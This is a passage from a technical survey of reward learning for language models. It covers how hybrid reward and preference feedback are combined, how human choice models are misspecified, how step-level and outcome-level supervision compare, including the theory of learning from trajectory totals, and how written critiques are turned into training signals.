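With $\alpha=0.9$, mistakes in the reward choice add heavily to regret, so the algorithm explores by duels about 99 per cent of the time. Its regret matches the simplified lower bound up to a constant factor, but can fail to match the general bound when the most informative opponent is not the best option. If mistakes in one signal add nothing to regret ($\alpha$ is 0 or 1), the algorithm explores only with that signal and its total regret stops growing with $T$, whereas that of elimination fusion keeps growing.

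In one simulation, elimination fusion had about 41 times as much regret as decomposition fusion, though it beat separate elimination by 81 per cent. Both elimination methods did worse than a baseline that ran the best known algorithm for each signal without sharing anything between them. Using a better algorithm thus reduced regret more than combining the feedback did, and doing both reduced it most.

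All the simulations satisfied the assumption that rewards and duels rank the options in the same order. If the rankings differ, elimination fusion resolves the conflict arbitrarily. For example, if a fast program wins on reward and a readable one wins duels, it eliminates whichever program either kind of feedback first shows to be worse. That depends on the size of the gaps between the programs, not on the designer's priorities.

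Two later papers assume a closer link. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) treats a reward as a noisy measurement of an option's hidden utility and a duel as a noisy measurement of the difference between two utilities, so both kinds of data improve the same estimates. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) combines rewards with users' comparisons of key terms and proves better regret bounds than those for rewards alone or for an adapted duel-only method. Its tests covered restaurant recommendations and choosing which language model should answer a query.

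Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This is less surprising given that a pass-or-fail reward, like a comparison, carries at most one bit.

### Feedback as a choice that reveals a reward

The idea of one hidden objective extends well beyond rewards and duels. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options $\mathcal C$. A *grounding function* $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour, so that the hidden reward $r$ can assign it a value. The person picks option $c$ with probability

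$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

In the *Boltzmann-rational* model of choice, people usually choose the option that is best under the hidden reward, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. With two options, this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that each option stands for |
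|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two attempts | The attempt itself |
| Demonstration | Any behaviour the person could have shown | That behaviour |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Staying where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| "Good" or "bad" | Either verdict | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| A hand-written reward | Any reward the designer could have written | What an agent trained on it does in the training environment |

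The entry for "good" and "bad" is a version of the relative judgement that COACH relies on. The meaning of an instruction also depends on what else the person could have said. For example, a robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

If each piece of feedback is independent once the reward is fixed, the learner multiplies the probabilities and applies Bayes' rule:

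$$P(r\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid r,\mathcal C_i)$$

Each kind of feedback can have its own $\beta_i$, which determines how much weight that feedback gets. The learner can also calculate which question would be most informative. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative, since someone who switches a robot off has decided that a gentle correction would not be enough.

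### When people do not choose that way

All of this depends on an accurate model of how people choose. Suppose reviewers are half as consistent as the designer assumes ($\beta$ is 0.5 instead of 1). A real gap of 2 then produces a 73 per cent preference, and the learner infers a gap of 1. This error is mild when all the data are comparisons by the same reviewers, because every gap shrinks by half and the best policy stays the same. But when the learner also has a base reward, the preferences count for half as much as they should.

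Other errors change the conclusion. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the nearby reward is about as good as the larger one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than irrationality the learner knew about. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

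The learner may also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet after failing to notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that people like flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, the median loss from such errors was zero, but the worst kind led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. This error is less likely with comparisons than with demonstrations, because the reviewer sees both options.

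In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a model of human behaviour must be to infer reward from demonstrations. With continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof requires a person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the model's error under a smoothness condition, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch away. Many simulated biases satisfied this condition, and in experiments that included real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. A better model of people should therefore give a better reward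 when their biases are ordinary ones.

Multiplying probabilities is dangerous when two sources conflict. Suppose one source puts an option's value at 0 and another at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The product is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the learner becomes more confident than either source about a value to which both assign almost no probability.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that the learner should become less certain in such cases. In one example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The flights cost \$1, \$2, \$6 and \$9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively. Her request corresponds to penalties of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, which favour the \$9 flight. Her past purchases correspond to penalties of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour,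 which favour the \$1 flight. Averaging the penalties selects the \$2 flight, which is not the best choice under either set. They would have the assistant treat every trade-off between these two as possible and ask Alice before it books. Asking is also sensible if speed and economy are two separate goals, since only she can say how much an hour is worth to her.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

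Recent experiments show that how a learner combines feedback matters. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the predictions. In a task with a simulated running robot, averaging did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In a walking task, it did no better than the typical single kind, even when they gave more weight to predictions with lower uncertainty.

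Averaging ignores that separately trained models may use different scales and contain different potential-based bonuses. Baur, Metz and colleagues (*MAVRL*, 2026) avoided this by training one reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together, with a separate formula for how each kind of feedback depends on the shared reward. They then trained agents on this model and measured their performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best score of an agent trained on the true reward.

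| Environment | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Average of separate models | One shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

The combined model did better than a single kind of feedback partly because it had more data, since it received the full amount of every kind. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, such as the lander. On the grids, one informative kind alone often did better than a mixture.

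The shared model also tolerated some wrong assumptions about how people give feedback. On two of the grids, Baur and colleagues made the simulated feedback noisier or differently calibrated than the model assumed. When only comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, the shared model kept at least 90 per cent of its normal performance, although a model trained on the faulty kind alone could fall to a tenth of its normal score. Faulty demonstrations cut the shared model's performance to between 38 and 50 per cent of normal.

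The simulations generated all of this feedback from a single true reward. When one source was wrong, the others still measured that reward, so the learner was right to treat the outlier as noise. If the comparisons had come from reviewers who cared about something the other sources didn't measure, the same robustness would have led the learner to discount those comparisons.

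## Labels on intermediate steps

Suppose a language model has to find the median of 8, 3, 5 and 10. It makes a mistake in its third step and answers 7 instead of 6.5.

| Step | What the model writes | Label | Chance of a right answer after this step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In order, the numbers are 3, 5, 8, 10 | Correct | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 2 | The median is the average of 5 and 8 | Correct | 0.80 | +0.40 |
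| 3 | 5 + 8 = 14 | Wrong | 0 | -0.80 |
| 4 | Half of 14 is 7, so the median is 7 | Builds on the error | 0 | 0 |

Outcome feedback on this solution is a single reward of 0. If one of the four solutions in the group is right, GRPO gives all of this solution's tokens an advantage of -0.25, including those for the correct sorting.

Process feedback labels each step, which lets an algorithm treat the steps differently. The last two columns use the step credit that Singh and colleagues tested, which is how much each step changes the chance of a right answer. That chance starts here at 25 per cent. Training then reinforces the first two steps and discourages the third. The credits still add up to -0.25, so the scheme penalizes the step responsible for the error without changing the total.

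A step's validity doesn't always match its effect on the chance of success. For example, a model asked for the median of 9, 4 and 2 might take the middle entry without sorting and get 4, which happens to be right. The outcome reward is 1, but a person checking the reasoning would mark the step wrong.

### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and also, among solutions with right answers, those that contained a wrong step. For each problem their 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions, and a reward model helped to choose one. These are the main results, in per cent:

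| How the model learned | Reward model trained on | Wrong answers | Wrong steps despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Outcomes | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| By imitating human solutions | Outcomes | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| By imitating human solutions | Step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| By imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcomes | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| By imitation, then reinforcement learning | Step labels | 12.9 | 3.8 |

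Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback is enough for right answers, but that sound reasoning needs process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. However, their "process-based" methods include imitating human solutions, and the largest gap in the table comes from that imitation. Among the models that imitated people, step labels made little difference. The estimates of reasoning errors are also noisy. The 12.4 per cent in the first row would be 2.1 per cent if an error counted only when both raters agreed, and 22.8 per cent if one rater were enough.

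Step labels may have added little because the outcome-trained reward model had already learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer benefit with harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. These labels carry the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, but they also locate the first mistake when it is wrong. This provides up to 3.3 bits of extra information if the mistake could be in any of ten steps.

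A reward model trained on these labels selected a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2 per cent of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. With identical solutions, step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. They suggest that little difference appeared in the work of Uesato and colleagues, whose dataset had few step labels, because of that shortage. But Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result shows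 that step labels improve the choice among finished solutions, not that they improve a policy.

### Step rewards in recent training

Much of the later work on reasoning used only outcome rewards, partly because step rewards take more work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, as trained on outcomes alone. It infers from OpenAI's published research that the company's reasoning models also used step rewards, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes outcome rewards as easy to collect and scale when a program can check the answer, and step rewards as harder to collect and easier to exploit if they are badly specified. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that step-level reward models work better than outcome-level ones in mathematics, but that evaluating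 steps is inherently more complex.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested step rewards in reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train a model of only half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. The model trained on this reward answered 63.7 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent for the outcome reward. Mixing the two rewards gave 61.1 per cent when the process reward had 90 per cent of the weight. When it had 10 per cent, the result was 49.3 per cent, lower than with the outcome reward alone.

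This reward combined the labels into one number for the whole answer, so it did not identify which step GRPO should reinforce. It still distinguished a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one, and it gave the learner intermediate results from the reference that the final answer does not contain. Better answers did not come with better reasoning. On 45 questions that Palandye and colleagues examined closely, 22 per cent of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent after outcome training. The process-trained model wrote long solutions with repeated and contradictory steps, even though the reward penalised excessive length.

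Step scorers can also give high scores to fluent solutions that are wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by centring the step scores so that wrong answers get no bonus on average, then adding the centred scores to the outcome advantage. The step scores still rank the answers in a group when all of them are wrong.

### Can a learner do without step labels?

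One can plausibly argue that step labels are statistically necessary. An attempt with 20 steps and two options at each step has about a million possible sequences of choices. A learner that sees only the total reward seems to need examples of a large share of these sequences, whereas one that sees every step's reward needs only a few examples of each option.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this argument fails in an important case. Their learner works *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and the outcome it sees is the sum of hidden step rewards. The data must also cover the relevant states and actions. For a policy $\pi$, the measure of coverage is

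$$C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

where $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. Suppose the recorded attempts chose between the two options at random, $\pi$ always takes the first option, and past choices do not affect the state. Then $C$ is 2, although the same ratio for complete attempts is $2^{20}$.

The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps, a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and total rewards between 0 and 1, its error in predicting the value of $\pi$ is at most proportional to

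$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound contains the small ratio and not the enormous one.

Fitting rewards to the totals of whole attempts works because attempts that pass through the same state can exchange endings. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, and two endings, C and D, can follow it. If A then C earns 5, A then D earns 3, and B then C earns 4, then B then D must earn 2, even if nobody has tried it. More generally, if the fitted rewards match the totals in the data, any large errors in the openings and endings that meet at a common state must cancel, so the errors for new combinations stay small too.

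Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much more data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each attempt. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps per attempt and $C$ is the coverage coefficient. At constant coverage, no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ by more than logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie compare this with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step rewards, so a learner with 20-step attempts would need roughly 20 times as many of them when it sees only totals, ignoring constants. The extra factor of $H$ appears even with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes entirely from combining many rewards into one number.

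This theory fits language models badly. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, and two different openings never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of complete texts. The guarantee for step rewards weakens in the same way, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but neither has a useful bound. A neural network may represent two differently worded drafts as being in the same position, but this measure of coverage still counts them as separate states.

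### When the outcome hides the steps

When the outcome is a sum over steps, a good step raises the total even if other steps are bad, but a proof fails if any step is invalid. Ren and Xie model such tasks with an outcome that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts in this setting, even when $C$ is at most 2.

A combination lock with 20 two-way switches has about a million possible settings. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a failed try rules out just one of them. With labels showing whether each switch is in the right position, a single try is enough to work out the whole combination.

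Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient that compares two candidate step rewards, $r$ and $r'$, and the outcomes $R$ and $R'$ they imply:

$$\kappa=\sup_{r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb{E}\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-R')^2\big]}$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ is large when very different step rewards produce nearly the same outcomes. Two lock combinations that differ in one switch give different rewards for that switch on every try, but they give different outcomes on only two of the $2^{20}$ settings. So $\kappa$ is at least $2^{19}$, or about 524,000. Learning takes a manageable number of attempts if $\kappa$ and a similar coefficient for planning one step at a time are both moderate, and the learner knows how steps combine into the outcome.

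The lock is an extreme case because a policy that starts with random settings almost never succeeds. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently, completes 20 steps without error in 36 per cent of attempts, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that collects its own data and so has to explore. The outcome is again the sum of the step rewards. If a single data distribution would cover every policy the learner might consider, outcome feedback again suffices, though the learner needs about $H$ times as much data as a comparable algorithm with step rewards. Without that condition, learning from outcomes can take exponentially more data than learning from step rewards, even with only two steps.

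Their construction hides one direction $v$ among a very large number of well-separated directions in $d$-dimensional space. The agent's first action is to choose a direction $a$, which also becomes the next state. Write $m=\langle a,v\rangle$ for how closely the choice matches the hidden direction. It is 1 for an exact match and at most $2/3$ for any other direction on the list. The average rewards of the two steps are

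$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[\max(m-\tfrac23,0)+m+1\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13(1-m)$$

| Match $m$ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The second reward indicates whether the learner is getting closer to the right direction, and a learner that sees it needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the learner sees only the total, the $+m$ and $-m$ cancel and every wrong direction earns the same amount on average, so it can only try directions one after another. The number of directions grows exponentially with $d$, and the construction allows about 640 million in 100 dimensions.

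This is consistent with the offline theorem. Each direction leads to its own state, so covering them all would take an exponentially large dataset, and the theorem's coverage term would also be exponential. Step rewards help because each one depends on the direction in a simple way, and this dependence cancels when the rewards are summed. Ren and Xie's lock has good coverage of individual steps, but it is hard because success is not a sum over steps.

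Outcome feedback can also mislead a learner's exploration in much smaller problems. Chen and colleagues describe a task whose first step always gives a reward of 0.20, followed by a choice between two actions with rewards of 0.20 and 0.19. A learner may wrongly estimate the first step's reward as 0 and the two actions' rewards as 0.38 and 0.39. It then chooses the second action and receives 0.39 in total, which matches its estimate. If it fits its reward model before planning, it can repeat this forever. A label of 0.20 on the first step would reveal the error immediately, as would estimating rewards and future values together with a preference for optimistic estimates, the approach their algorithm takes.

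### A policy's advantages as step rewards

A designer who has only outcomes can construct step rewards from them. Take any fixed policy $\mu$, let it finish the task from various intermediate points, and use the results to estimate its advantage function $A^\mu$. Jia and colleagues prove that if the learner trains on $A^\mu$ in place of the original reward, the best policy stays the same. For every policy $\pi$,

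$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is the expected total of the original reward and $J_{A^\mu}$ that of the advantages. Without discounting, the advantage is

$$A^\mu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]-V^\mu(s)$$

which is the original reward plus, on average, a potential-based bonus with $V^\mu$ as the potential. The bonus therefore lowers every policy's total by the same amount, the starting value $J(\mu)$. If the advantages are estimates, the possible loss grows with the estimation error, the number of steps and the lack of coverage.

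The same is not true of the action values $Q^\mu$. In an equivalent version of Jia and colleagues' counterexample, an agent picks one of two doors and then one of two actions. The actions behind the left door give rewards of 1 and 0, and those behind the right door give 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes left and takes the worse action behind either door.

| Path | True reward | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
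|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on $Q^\mu$ goes right and loses a third of the available reward, because $Q^\mu$ counts future reward twice, once at the door and again behind it. The same problem affects the step reward in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which is the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far, added up over steps with a discount. With a discount factor of 1, a solution that spends ten steps at a 90 per cent chance of success collects 9 points, while one that finishes in three steps at the same chance collects 2.7. Rewarding the change in this probability avoids favouring the longer solution.

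The theorem allows any $\mu$, but not every $\mu$ is useful. A $\mu$ that fails from every intermediate point has a value of zero everywhere, so its advantages reduce to the outcome reward. The only information the method adds is more outcomes, and it can require a lot of extra computation, as it did for Singh and colleagues.

### Step judgements from outcome training

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to judge steps without giving it any step labels. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on whether the answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct, regardless of its step labels. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote, so training reinforces careful checking of steps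 if it leads to better verdicts.

Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A published seven-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, although it had a different starting model and did not write out its reasoning. The gain was much smaller when the four-billion-parameter model chose the best of eight solutions, where it picked a right answer in 72.8 per cent of cases before training and 73.3 per cent after.

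Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a bound on information. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning, $R$ what the model represents internally before it reasons, and $P_e$ its rate of wrong verdicts. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Suppose the outcome is uncertain by 0.9 bits before reasoning, the verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning then contains at least $0.9-0.47-0.1=0.33$ bits about the steps.

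The bound cannot exceed one bit, since the outcome is only right or wrong. A model could satisfy it by detecting that some step was wrong without identifying which one, so the evidence that training teaches a model to locate errors comes from the experiments.

The formula helps identify where the method should fail. The first term is small if the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps. The second stays large if training doesn't improve the verdicts. The third is large when valid steps do not determine the outcome. This is often the case with agents that use tools, because a task can fail from a missing action rather than a wrong one. On a benchmark of such tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

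The starting model also has to be able to express its checks as reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its score for finding wrong steps peaked early and then fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a shortcut. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not show this decline. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model's step score by 13.9 points when it reasoned in writing before labeling, but by only 0.7 points when it had to print labels without reasoning.

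### When to pay for step labels

If the outcome measures everything the designer wants and the model already succeeds fairly often, step labels mainly help to assign credit. Ren and Xie's result suggests that, when rewards add up across steps and the data have good coverage, labelling every step of a 20-step attempt is worth roughly as much as 20 attempts with outcome labels. If a program can check answers almost for free, generating more attempts will often be cheaper than hiring an annotator. A model that can already recognise a valid step may also learn to label steps from outcomes, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

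Step labels help more when complete attempts almost never succeed. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no signal, but an annotator can provide one by marking the first wrong step, and a written critique could also explain the mistake. The choice of solutions to label also matters. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their annotators wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In their small-scale experiments, a similar strategy made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

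The case for human labels is strongest when the designer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers, for example in a mathematics tutor. Suppose a model takes the middle entry of an unsorted list as the median. If this shortcut happens to give the right answer on every test list, checking final answers won't expose the mistake. The equivalence theorems don't apply here, because they assume that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Advantages would favour the shortcut because it raises the chance of success, and Fan and colleagues' method would penalise a judge that rejected the answer because of the shortcut. A person's label on that step adds information about the target objective that the outcome lacks. To get such labels, the designer should have annotators check solutions with right answers, which made up only about 14 per cent of the solutions in Lightman and colleagues' dataset.

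## Turning written critiques into training signals

A step label can mark the line where a program that computes a median goes wrong. A written critique can also explain the mistake and suggest a fix, but GRPO and similar algorithms need numerical rewards, and reducing the critique to a score discards most of it. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who enjoys a cake's ganache and wants more cherries but writes down only "4/5", so the baker may have to bake many more cakes to learn that the judge wanted more cherries.

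### How much a comment can tell a learner

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that never sees its reward. In each round, the learner chooses an action, such as a complete solution to a problem, and receives a written comment on it. As in the bandit problem, the aim is to keep regret low.

The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the task in enough detail to determine the reward for every action and the comments that action would receive. In the median task, for example, the correct answer for a list of even length might be the average of the two middle entries under one hypothesis and the lower of the two under another.

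Learning is possible under three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
- The learner can check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis.
- The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one. Individual comments may be wrong.

The consistency check can only rule hypotheses out. Suppose the learner has three hypotheses about a coin's probability of landing heads, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. It bets on heads and reads "miss", which is consistent with all three. If the comment adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the learner can discard 0.5.

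Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its *transfer eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the largest number of actions a learner can try in a row while the comments on earlier actions still leave the reward of the next one uncertain. They work it out for a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of $L$ steps with $n$ options for each step:

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps |
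|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $n^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first error is | $nL$ | 50 |
| Where the first error is, and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

With pass-or-fail feedback, each failure rules out only one sequence, as with the combination lock. If the learner knows where the first error is, it can try up to ten options for the first step, keep the right one and move on to the next. With a correction, it doesn't have to search within each step. Lightman and colleagues' step labels already located the first error, so in this example the critique adds only the reduction from about 50 attempts to 5. The full solution in the last row is a demonstration. All the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

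Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the comments badly. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors in $T$, its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ counts the hypotheses that differ noticeably from each other. The bound on average regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the learner can extract a score from each comment and check hypotheses by their squared error in predicting it, the total grows only as $\sqrt T$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

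No algorithm can achieve low regret if the comments have no connection to the reward. Random text makes the dimension infinite, and a reviewer who discusses only variable names can't teach a learner to compute medians, however many comments they write. But Xu and colleagues prove that if comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as rewards do, the dimension is at most a constant times the corresponding dimension for learning from reward.

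The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the other actions' rewards, the task is trivial, even though the dimension may be infinite. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats each comment as evidence of a requirement that the output violates. The learner searches for a region of outputs that meet all the requirements, so it does not need to learn every reward.

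### When the critic is absent

The learner in this theory receives comments for as long as it acts. Xu and colleagues tested HELiX the same way, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play Battleship and Minesweeper and giving it comments on its moves. HELiX earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting, but it did not change the model's parameters. Most users want a good answer on the first attempt, before any critic has seen it.

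If the goal is a single finished text, changing the model's parameters may be unnecessary. Stanford AI Lab describes Feedback Descent, in which a language model repeatedly edits a prompt, a drawing or the written formula of a molecule in response to accumulated comments. In molecular design, the method needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations on average than a reinforcement learning method. The improvement is stored in the edited text. That is enough for a designer who wants one molecule, but it may not help a model solve a new puzzle.

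Training a model to revise can have a similar limitation. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. If ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward for both answers, the model can increase that total just by getting better at following critiques, without improving its first answer. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, models trained this way got 35.2 per cent of first answers right, compared with 37.3 per cent for models trained with GRPO on single answers.

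### Learning from the revised answer

Song and colleagues call their setting Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF). Their first method, RLTF-SD, uses self-distillation to teach the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. The model writes a first answer $y_0$ to a question $x_0$, and a critic comments on it. The model then writes a revised answer $y_1$ from a prompt $x_1$ containing the question, the first answer and the critique. The base reward scores $y_1$, but the update changes the probability of $y_1$ given the question alone.

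The model samples revised answers from a different distribution than first answers, and importance weights can correct for this exactly. The weight $w(y)$ of an answer is its probability given the question alone, $\pi(y\mid x_0)$, divided by its probability given the longer prompt, $\pi(y\mid x_1)$. Summed over all possible answers, with $R$ as the base reward,

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_1)\,w(y)\,R(x_0,y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_0)\,R(x_0,y)$$

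The left side is the average weighted reward of revised answers. The probability $\pi(y\mid x_1)$ cancels, leaving the average reward of first answers on the right. Differentiating $\pi(y\mid x_0)$ inside the weight gives an unbiased gradient for first answers, as long as the revising model can produce every answer the model might give at first.

Suppose a correct median program has probability 0.01 before the critique and 0.8 after it. Eight first attempts include a success about 8 per cent of the time, while eight revisions almost always do. Each successful revision gets a weight of $0.01/0.8=0.0125$, so the weighted average is still 0.01. With exact weights, the critique makes useful examples easier to find without changing the expected update.

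Song and colleagues nevertheless drop the weights, because they make the gradient too noisy. The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences add up. If each of 200 tokens is 5 per cent more probable without the critique than with it, the answer's weight is about 17,000. If each is 5 per cent less probable, the weight is about 0.00004. A few answers can then dominate the estimate. The unweighted gradient is

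$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\big[A(x_0,y_1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage. This gradient is biased because it favours the kinds of successful answers that the model writes after reading a critique. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Knights and Knaves and mathematics, it worked better than two versions that kept the weights but limited their size.

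### Comparing revisions with first answers

The advantage also needs a baseline. GRPO would compare each revised answer with the average reward of the other revisions, but this often produces no update when critiques work well. If each revision succeeds with probability 0.95, all eight in a group succeed about 66 per cent of the time, and every advantage is then zero.

RLTF-SD uses the average reward of the first answers as its baseline:

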